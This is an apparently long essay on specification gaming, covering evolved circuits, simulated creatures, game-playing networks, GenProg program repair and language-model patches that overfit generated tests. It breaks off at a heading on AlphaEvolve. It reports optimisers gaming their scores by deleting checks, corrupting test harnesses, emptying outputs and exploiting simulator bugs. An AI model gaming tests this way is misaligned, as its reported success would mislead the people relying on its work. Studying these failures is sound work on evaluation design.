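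The robust version of the tone discriminator followed in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, by Thompson and Layzell (2000). Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of lecture slides about the experiment, give the main details. Every candidate ran on four FPGAs at once, and its score was

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄),

where each E is the difference between the outputs for the two tones on one chip, minus a penalty if the output keeps switching during a single tone.

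Because a circuit's score is its minimum across the chips, it cannot make up for failing on one chip by excelling on the others. Suppose that one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0.6 on the fourth, while another scores 0.85 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.9 to 0.85, but the second ranks higher because its minimum is 0.85 rather than 0.6.

The search held only one candidate at a time, made three random changes to the cells' settings, and reversed them if the score fell. According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but nobody could explain exactly why it worked.

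The experiment does not prove that varied conditions alone made the difference, because this time the search could also synchronise individual cells with a clock. If the final circuit took its timing from the clock, some of its stability came from the clock.

Research of this kind then largely stopped. Whitley and colleagues blame the manufacturer, Xilinx, for discontinuing the only suitable family of chips. The bit format of those chips was public, while makers of later FPGAs kept their formats secret and encrypted them. Other researchers instead cite how long the tests took and how hard it was to evolve anything larger. Whitley and colleagues resumed the experiments on a newer, cheap chip after independent engineers worked out its format.

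Before any circuits were evolved, the same hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.50, 9.91, 9.54 and 9.37 MHz on four chips of one model, a spread of nearly 6%. Even this hand-designed circuit depended on the individual chip, because only the delays in the silicon set its frequency. Engineers normally avoid this problem by adding a clock. Thompson's first experiment did not allow one, so part of the fragility that people attribute to evolution came from the task.

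### An oscillator that was really a receiver

An oscillator produces a repeating electrical signal. In a conventional one, a capacitor discharges through a resistor, and their values set the frequency. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator that reached a precise frequency, 25 kHz, without capacitors.

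Layzell had built an "evolvable motherboard", a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, reports that the full board has about 1,500 switches and that a computer can set them all in less than a millisecond. For this experiment Layzell plugged in ten transistors, and the search determined which switches were closed. The switches are also semiconductor devices, with some resistance and a little capacitance, so a candidate circuit could use them as extra components.

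At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation, by its frequency and strength. This failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search had nothing to build on. So he also rewarded the strength of the output even when it was only noise. The score became

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the amplitude of the output, k is a constant, f_target is 25 kHz, and f is the average of 20 frequency readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest, f_min / f_max, rewards a constant frequency. If f was 60 Hz or less, the candidate received only a. This cut-off kept the evaluator from mistaking mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, for oscillation. Layzell had therefore thought of one signal from outside that a circuit might pick up.

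Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory. The evaluator took its 20 readings within 2 milliseconds, and such a signal could be steady enough over that time to look like an oscillation.

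This could score well under the formula. Suppose, using invented figures, that the signal averages 24 kHz over those 2 milliseconds and the lowest reading is 90% of the highest. The candidate then gets 0.9 × 24/25, or about 86%, of the second term's maximum. What the signal does before and after the readings does not affect the score.

A receiver needs an aerial and, because the signal is weak, an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial and led to the input, an open switch whose resistance to the signal was at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed that the input was sensitive. When somebody held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something connected to earth.

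The hand test is good evidence that the board could pick up weak electric fields, but weaker evidence that the computers were the source. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, yet they name the computers as the source without qualification. They describe no test with the computers switched off, which would have been the most direct check.

*Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reported in New Scientist that a "self-organising" circuit had stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver. The search set the switches from outside, so the circuit did not reorganise itself. It amplified whatever radio signals were around it, and Bird and Layzell do not report that it tuned in to a station or decoded a message.

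Layzell's other circuits also depended on things in the room. Some early ones worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because it gave current a path to ground. He checked this by simulating a circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. If he loaded the same design again, it ran whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. The circuit probably needed an initial electric charge that only the original order left behind. Thompson's reset between candidates was meant to exclude leftovers from earlier tests, but a reset before loading can't remove a charge that arises during loading.

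A score that measures only part of the signal can mislead a search even when the surroundings have no influence. Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse generator on their newer chip and scored candidates by the number of pulses in one second. The best circuit produced the right number, but its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals because the score did not require even spacing.

### Did either circuit cheat?

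One could argue that neither Thompson's winning circuit nor Layzell's cheated, although Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) said the radio circuit had. Both circuits were physical devices, the evaluator measured what they did in the room where they evolved, and neither researcher had forbidden the use of nearby cells or stray signals.

The reply is right about the tone discriminator. Thompson wanted a circuit that told the two tones apart, and he got one. He had also left the search free to use any physical effect in the chip, to see what it could do without the usual design rules. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range it had been exposed to during evolution, and he thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

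Unlike the other circuit, the radio failed at its task even in the room where it evolved. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the radio only amplified a signal from another source. Its output would have disappointed even someone who cared about nothing else, because it was weak and its frequency wandered. The circuit scored well despite failing, which makes it specification gaming in the sense used here, though "cheating" suggests an intention that switches and transistors cannot have.

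| Circuit | Did the job where it evolved? | What it relied on | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's first tone discriminator | Yes | Its block of cells and the temperature | Score about 7% lower in a new block; stray pulses when too hot or cold |
| Successful oscillators | Yes | Individual transistors | Frequency up to 30% different |
| Oscillators sensitive to the soldering iron | Yes | A steady power supply and an initial charge | Oscillation stopped |
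| "Radio" circuits | No | Signals in the air | No result reported |

The oscillators that relied on the soldering iron did what Layzell asked, by any reading of the task, until somebody at the next bench unplugged it. Whether that is a failure depends on where the circuits have to work. Every electronic device depends on its surroundings to some extent, and manufacturers state the temperatures and voltages in which theirs will run. Nobody could have written such a statement for these oscillators in advance. Layzell might not have known that the iron mattered if it had stayed plugged in.

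This kind of dependence may also be welcome. Bird studied how animals evolve new senses, and for him the radio was the interesting result. A simulated creature can respond only to signals that a programmer has put into its world, so it can never evolve a sense that nobody planned, but a circuit on Layzell's board could. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sensor this way, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask made in 1958. Pask passed current through a dish of iron salt solution, where metal threads grew between the electrodes, and he rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, the threads formed a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

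In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) propose that conventional engineering methods never consider most of the possible circuits, and that evolution can find some of these, which may be better. But a search that is free to find a new sensor can also produce a circuit that depends on a soldering iron. Bird and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that constraints make circuits more robust but give up any advantages of unconventional design, such as new sensors.

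Varying the test conditions would help the tone discriminator more than the oscillators. If each candidate discriminator were tested on several chips, a circuit that relied on one chip would score badly on the others. Layzell could have tested every candidate oscillator inside a shielded box to block the radio signals, but a circuit that amplified noise from its own components would still have earned the reward for amplitude.

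## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited bugs in their worlds

Thompson's and Layzell's circuits could use any physical effect in the hardware, whereas a simulated creature can use only the physics that somebody programmed, including the programmer's mistakes. The best-known examples come from Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who evolved creatures made of blocks that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successful ones on film and refers viewers to a separate reel of "bloopers", in which creatures scored well by methods he had not expected.

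### One genome for body and controller

Sims's genome is a graph of nodes joined by connections. Each node specifies the size of a rigid block, the type of joint that attaches it to the previous block, and how far the joint can turn. Each connection gives the position, angle and scale at which the next block attaches. To build a creature, the program starts at one node and follows the connections, adding blocks. Two connections to the same node produce a pair of matching legs, and a connection that loops back to its own node produces a chain of segments, up to a limit set in the genome.

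Inside each node is a smaller graph that describes part of the controller. Sensors measure joint angles, contacts and the direction of the light. Their signals go to simple units that add, compare or store values, or oscillate, and the outputs of these units set the forces at the joints. When the program copies a leg, it also copies the leg's control circuit, so one mutation can change every copy.

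Sims typically ran 50 to 100 generations of 300 creatures, keeping the best fifth each time and replacing the rest with the survivors' offspring. Each test lasted perhaps ten seconds of simulated time. He scored swimmers by the speed of their centre of mass, based on their greatest distance from the start, so swimming in circles earned few points. Speed late in the test counted for more, which favoured steady swimming over a single push. He also scored walkers by speed, but ignored vertical movement.

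### Towers that fell over

Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report in their collection of anecdotes that his first land creatures scored well for speed without needing legs. They evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some turned somersaults, which carried them further.

If a thin tower *h* metres tall topples while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves *h*/2 metres sideways. Its average speed over ten seconds is *h*/20 metres per second, so a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 metres per second without any controller. Every mutation that adds height raises the score a little, whereas a useful leg needs a joint, a force and the right timing all at once.

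Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature collapse before its test. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, then began measuring. He published this remedy in 1994, so the evidence for the falling creatures does not depend on later recollection.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he bred jumping creatures on a different simulator. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but those creatures were heavy heads on long poles that kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

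### Energy from large time steps

The falling towers obeyed the laws of motion but exploited a flaw in the scoring. Other creatures gained energy that the simulator should not have supplied. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, or even rounding errors, and remarked that this was an amusing but not very practical way to debug a simulator.

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water, because errors in the simulator's arithmetic added energy. They also describe jumpers that knocked the corners of two of their own blocks together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

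The swimmers benefited from a weakness in Euler's method, a simple way to calculate motion in small time steps. The method holds velocity and force at their starting values throughout each step. Suppose a 1-kilogram weight sits on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Pulling the weight out 1 metre stores 50 joules in the spring. If the weight is then released from rest, Euler's method with a step of 0.01 seconds gives it a speed of 1 metre per second after one step. But the method leaves the weight where it was, because its speed at the start of the step was zero. The spring still holds 50 joules, and the weight now has an extra half joule of kinetic energy. A real weight would have moved about 5 millimetres, and the spring would have lost that half joule.

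The same thing happens at every step. If *h* is the step and ω is the square root of stiffness divided by mass, the method multiplies the total energy by

1 + (*h*ω)²

each time. In the example ω is 10, so energy grows by 1% per step. Over a ten-second test without friction, the growth depends heavily on how fast the part moves:

| Motion | Step | Energy after ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (ω = 1) | 0.01 s | 1.1 times the original |
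| Fast (ω = 10) | 0.01 s | About 21,000 times |
| Fast (ω = 10) | 0.001 s | 2.7 times |

In simulated water, a moving part pushes the creature along but loses energy to drag. A creature that twitches fast enough can keep swimming because errors in the simulation's arithmetic replace that energy. Sims switched to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. Rerunning a suspicious winner with smaller steps would distinguish the two kinds of shortcut, since a twitching swimmer would slow down but a tower would fall just as far.

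Smaller time steps make a simulation slower, so programmers look for ways to avoid them. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies were more stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the lowest of these sank into the ground between one long step and the next. The simulator pushed them out again with a corrective force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the step calculation.

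Overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it, can cause even larger errors. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He got near-perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The winning controllers braked so violently that the number for the force overflowed and came out as zero, which was scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

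### What Taylor and Massey had to add

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs, with a commercial physics engine instead of custom code. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how much work it took to get the score right, even for moving forwards. Some swimmers gave one push at the start and then coasted to a halt. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Giving more weight to movement late in the test, as Sims had done, helped somewhat, but populations still often got stuck with one-push swimmers. Taylor and Massey also tried scoring each creature by the body part that had moved least.

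Some creatures produced forces too large for the physics engine to handle at its usual time step of 0.05 seconds. Errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions, which a score based on distance could have rewarded. Taylor and Massey therefore counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the test when there were too many. They also watched for extreme velocities and stopped testing any creature that had already blown apart.

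They expected any such project to need similar checks, whichever engine it used. They acknowledged that a detailed score could probably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but writing one would defeat part of the purpose, which was to get creatures from a short description of the task. The biologist Tom Ray used the same engine and deliberately kept some of the unstable creatures. He chose parents by eye and liked bodies that flew apart and then came back together.

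### A move too far away to store

Software opponents can be part of the evaluator too. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a tournament of five-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses, on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose units for move coordinates had an exponential response, so it could choose squares enormously far away. Lehman and colleagues report that the network won many games by playing such a move immediately. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

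The explanation is plausible because a program that stores every square of a rectangle needs 100 million entries to include a move 10,000 squares away in both directions. At one byte each, that is 100 megabytes, more memory than most computers had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have been unaffected. The move was apparently legal, since the board had no edge, but it won because of how the other students had written their programs.

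The story is a recollection of a class project two decades earlier. It cites papers on the method but none on the tournament, and it omits which opponents the network faced while it evolved. The omission matters because selection could favour distant moves only if some of those opponents also crashed.

### A million points from an unknown bug

A game-playing case is much easier to check. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers received the screen image and chose joystick moves. In each round, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each and let each play one game. It then moved the original network's numbers towards a weighted average of the best 50 copies. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

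In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. One solution repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with the player. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first explained that killing the enemy earned enough points to win back the lost life. Lehman and colleagues later described it as a known bug in which the game does not deduct a life.

In the other solution, the player finished the first level and then hopped about apparently at random. The cubes blinked, the game did not move on to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The previous best was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly.

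The trick was unreliable. Of three full training runs with this method, one produced a network that averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, while the others averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the successful network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which differed only in their starting conditions. This split is consistent with the published figures, since eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,500 would give almost exactly the reported average and its standard deviation of 433,050.

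The researchers did not know why the bug occurred, and it seems nobody had reported it before. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, as saying this "certainly doesn't look right". But Davis did not know the code of the Atari version, so his surprise is only weak evidence that the bug was new.

The evidence that the bug exists is much stronger. The team published its code and videos, and the trick has since worked on an original Atari console, so a fault in the researchers' software is an unlikely explanation. The team also reported the runs that failed. Recollections rarely include failed runs, so they can show that something happened once but not how often to expect it. Nobody can now find out how many attempts it took to evolve the five-in-a-row network.

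### A normal curve and a flying robot

Exploits like Sims's still turn up in student projects. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a note from the University of Tsukuba dated 4 March, describes a student who used a standard genetic algorithm to evolve virtual soft robots. On the graph, the best score started low, rose over the generations and levelled off, as expected. The supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video of the winner. The video showed the robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

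The note does not identify the bug, so it adds little to what Sims and Cheney found about the causes. One video was enough to expose the exploit because flying robots are easy to spot. The supervisor points out that the same fault could occur in problems where nobody can watch the result.

### Newer simulators with similar faults

Professional physics engines can still create energy from nothing. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which simulated robots put objects into containers. In one test, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, which increased its kinetic energy about 12,000-fold, and the can flew out of the basket.

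The group traced such throws to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 that made the engine report overlaps between objects that were not touching. The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and removing it in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. Using the threshold from a later version reduced the number of affected scripted demonstrations on this task from 18 to 1. The robots were not exploiting these errors, which usually made them fail. But the corrective push closely resembles the one that moved Cheney's soft robots, and a search that rewarded speed could select for it.

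Reinforcement learning, which improves a single controller by trial and error, produces similar exploits. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues argue that such surprises are common to learning systems generally, not only evolution. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a controller for a legged robot earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the feet, but the physical robot could not reproduce the movement. Some designers now plan for such exploits. The reward in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) includes two penalties meant specifically to discourage exploiting the simulator's physics.

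*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks that learn from recordings to predict how a robot will move. Several of these simulators were accurate on held-out recordings but useless for training a controller. None of the 10,000 recorded moments included a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. At most one in 512 episodes inside the single-network simulators ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 test episodes outside them.

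Training had pushed the controllers into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those a successful controller visited. The held-out recordings contained only more good walking, so they could not be used to test the simulator's predictions in those situations. Penalising the controller for entering situations where the simulator was uncertain did not solve the problem on its own.

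## Evolved program repairs that passed the tests without fixing the program

In automatic program repair, the candidate is a program and the fitness function is a test suite, a set of checks that each run the program on some input and test whether the result is acceptable. The best-known evolutionary repair system is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009).

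### How GenProg searches for a repair

GenProg needs the source code of a faulty C program, some tests that the program already passes and at least one that it fails. The passing tests represent behaviour that a repair must keep, and the failing test triggers the bug. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. Statements that run only in the failing test are the likeliest places for an edit.
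2. Create a population of patches by making random edits to the program. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it for such a copy.
3. Apply each patch, compile the program and run the tests.
4. Choose parents by score, mix their edits and add new random ones.
5. Stop when a patched program passes every test or the time runs out, then remove any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

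The score is a weighted count of passed tests:

F = w₁ × (old passes kept) + w₂ × (old failures now passed).

According to *ARJA* (2017), a paper on a later repair system, early versions of GenProg evolved the whole program as a tree, and later ones evolved only the list of edits, which made large programs manageable. GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another.

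One of the bugs it repaired had frozen Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of a leap year. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues described the case in the presentation *Fixing software bugs in 10 minutes or less using evolutionary computation*. To find the year, the player's code kept subtracting a year's worth of days from a count of days while the count was above 365. In leap years, it subtracted only if the count was above 366, so on day 366 the count stayed the same and the loop never ended. A test that checked only whether the program stopped would also accept a patch that deleted the loop. The tests that the program already passed are supposed to prevent this by checking that it still handles other dates correctly.

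By 2012 the team had tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The team reported repairs for 55 of the defects. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014) puts the average cost of a successful repair at $7.32 in rented computing time.

### An empty list and a deleted file

Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

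Three hypothetical tests show why this gets a perfect score. Suppose the buggy program swaps the smallest number into first place and then stops, and a test passes if no number in the output is larger than the one after it.

| Input | Correct output | Buggy program | Empty-list program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 (pass) | Nothing (pass) |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 (fail) | Nothing (pass) |
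| 4, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4 (pass) | Nothing (pass) |

An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order, so it passes all three tests and would pass any held-out test of the same kind with new inputs. Requiring the output to have as many numbers as the input would not be enough, because a program could then print 0, 0, 0. The test also has to check that each number in the input appears the same number of times in the output.

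In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, although all of them were visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave a perfect score when there was no correct output to compare against. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper on evolving assembly code for this case, so the system may not have been GenProg.

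With the three tests above, the target files would contain "1, 2", "1, 2, 3" and "1, 4, 4". Suppose the scoring code counts the numbers in the target file that the output gets wrong, and treats a missing file as an empty one. The buggy program then makes two errors on the second test, because it prints 3 and 2 where the file has 2 and 3. Once another candidate has deleted the files, every program scores zero errors whatever it prints, so selection no longer has any basis for preferring one candidate to another.

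The two cases need different remedies. The sorting check was too weak. Comparing output with the target files was a sound test, but it stopped working because candidates could write to the evaluator's files. Treating a missing file as a failure would remove the reward for deleting one, and storing the files where candidates can't reach them would prevent the deletion.

Lehman and colleagues also mention a project that limited each candidate's processor time to stop runaway programs. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. In all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. The accounts come from people close to the work, but they don't establish how often a patch that passes its tests is wrong.

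### A second look at 414 patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches behind the 2012 result. They applied each patch, ran the program on the inputs in its test suite and compared the output with the correct output. They then examined the patches that passed to see whether each one removed the defect.

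| GenProg patches | Number | Defects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on every test input | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

Two faults in the evaluator explain all 304 patches that failed at the first step. One affected libtiff, a library for handling TIFF images. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program reported no error when it finished, not the image it had produced. This let through 137 bad patches.

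The other 167 were patches to PHP, a programming language. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran it with the patched copy of the language, so a patch could change how the script testing it behaved. Some patches made the script report success even though a test had failed. Others crashed PHP, which the harness also accepted because it checked only one part of the result code, and a crash left that part at zero.

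The remaining 105 patches passed properly run tests but were still wrong, usually because the test suite was missing tests. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit statement. Often the test suite had one test that triggered the bug in a feature and no other test that used the feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature.

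One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow, the kind of error that Feldt's brake controllers had exploited. A test triggered the check wrongly, but none required it to catch a real overflow. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. An earlier study had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this is less surprising if most of the patches just delete something.

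Qi and colleagues argue that it was clear which patches were correct for these defects, though this can be a matter of opinion. They wrote a new test to expose each wrong patch that had passed the original tests, and the programmers' own fixes passed the new tests. The patches they judged correct behaved the same way as the programmers' fixes.

### Whether better tests would have helped

Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added their new tests and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added a test for each of those defects, it found no patches, so the better tests ruled out wrong repairs but did not help GenProg find correct ones.

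One possible reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct repair. A later system with a wider range of edits could produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could produce only three of those patches.

The scoring may also have been at fault. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so the unpatched program passed every test but one. If ten tests pass and one fails, the unpatched program scores 10w₁ and a full repair scores 10w₁ + w₂, with no intermediate score for a patch that is half right. Selection then has few differences in score to act on, as in Thompson's failed early attempts at evolving circuits, and the search becomes close to random. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

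Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test how much the evolutionary search contributed. Kali works through a ranked list of statements and tries forcing a condition to be true or false, inserting a return, or deleting the statement. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

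Kali's correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair, and even a wrong deletion can help a programmer find the faulty lines. But if a fixed list of deletions does at least as well as evolution, GenProg's results on these defects provide little evidence about how inventive evolutionary search is, and more about how much code could be deleted without failing the tests.

### Patches that fit one set of tests

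Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with two independent test suites for each program. Students in an introductory C course had written the six small programs, including one that returns the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment. The researchers generated the other, mostly with software, to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

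GenProg tried to repair 778 faulty student programs using the instructor's tests. For 466 of them, it produced at least one patch that passed all the tests used to build it. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was as likely to break other behaviour as to fix it. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out tests.

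The results were much worse when the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests were held out. One student's median program returned no value when the second number was the smallest and the first was the largest, so it failed one of the six generated tests. GenProg dropped one of the program's correct conditions and added a rule that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first.

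| Input | Median | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (used for repair) | 1 | No value | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | No value | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The patched program passed all six generated tests because only one of them had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median. On the instructor's seven tests, the program passed six before the patch and five after it. The generated tests were sound but too few, unlike in the case of the empty list, which no new input would have exposed.

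Removing unnecessary edits did not reduce the overfitting. Smith and colleagues also ran GenProg up to 20 times on the same bug and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting patches, but this was no better than using a single patch.

### The response from GenProg's developers

Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, co-wrote this study, making it the nearest thing to a reply from the GenProg team. It concedes that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to build patches and to judge them. It also partly defends GenProg by reporting that the students' own final programs overfitted too, with no statistically significant difference from GenProg's patches. The students were beginners, so this is a modest standard. The study appeared within two months of Qi and colleagues' paper, so it was probably not written in response.

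The team also published a new collection of defects in 2015, and Le Goues's group, squaresLab, asks researchers on its website to use it instead of the 2012 one. In 2019 the original GenProg paper won its conference's award for most influential paper. A bibliography by Langdon links to Le Goues's slides for the occasion, titled "It does what you say, not what you mean".

### Judging repairs written by language models

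Researchers later looked for ways to catch bad patches automatically. Yang (2017) describes Opad, which generates extra inputs and rejects patches that make the program crash or misuse memory. It caught 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and similar systems. A patch that gives a wrong answer without crashing or misusing memory can still pass, because Opad has no correct outputs for the extra inputs to compare against.

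Language models now write most automatic repairs and also supply the edits for some evolutionary searches. Researchers usually judge these models' repairs with tests withheld from the repair system. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the system receives the code of a real Python project and a user's description of a problem. Hidden tests then check whether its patch solves the problem without breaking other features.

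*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) used 449 of these problems to measure how often patches that pass the tests available during repair fail the hidden ones. One system wrote the patches and another wrote a test from each problem description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The rate for GPT-4o was 33.0%. Both models are old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

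They then let Claude revise the patches that had failed the generated tests, or the tests themselves, for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, but about two-thirds of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. In one case, a program wrongly changed double quotation marks to single ones, and the revised patch chained three text replacements just to satisfy the generated test. Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem, since most of the revised patches that passed still failed the hidden tests.

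These results are more encouraging than GenProg's, as repair improved the programs' average performance on the hidden tests. But the rates cannot be compared directly with the five correct patches out of 110, because Qi and colleagues examined each patch individually, while Ahmed and Shinnar relied on a second set of tests. Ahmed and Shinnar acknowledge that hidden tests are only a proxy for correctness. Some of the 179 patches that passed both sets may still be wrong, and a hidden test that is too strict can reject a good repair.

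Ahmed and Shinnar also gave the models the benchmark's own tests for each bug and hid only the tests for features that already worked. Of the 223 patches by Claude that passed the bug tests, 13 broke something else.

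## Code search driven by language models and its false results

GenProg could only rearrange or delete statements that a program already contained, whereas a language model can write new ones. Several recent systems use a language model as the mutation step in an otherwise similar evolutionary search. These searches have found new mathematical constructions, but they have also produced programs whose apparent record speeds proved false when somebody examined the code.

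### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which Google DeepMind built. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent from its archive of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
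2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the task description and any advice from the user.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. A promising program goes into the archive with its score.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive balances scores against variety. It can keep several separate populations, called islands, or the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

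A call to a language model takes far more computation than a random edit, but the search needs far fewer candidates. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of model outputs to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can evolve hundreds of lines. They also write that automatic evaluation lets the system avoid the model's incorrect suggestions, but this works only for mistakes the evaluator can detect.

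### A result that anyone can check

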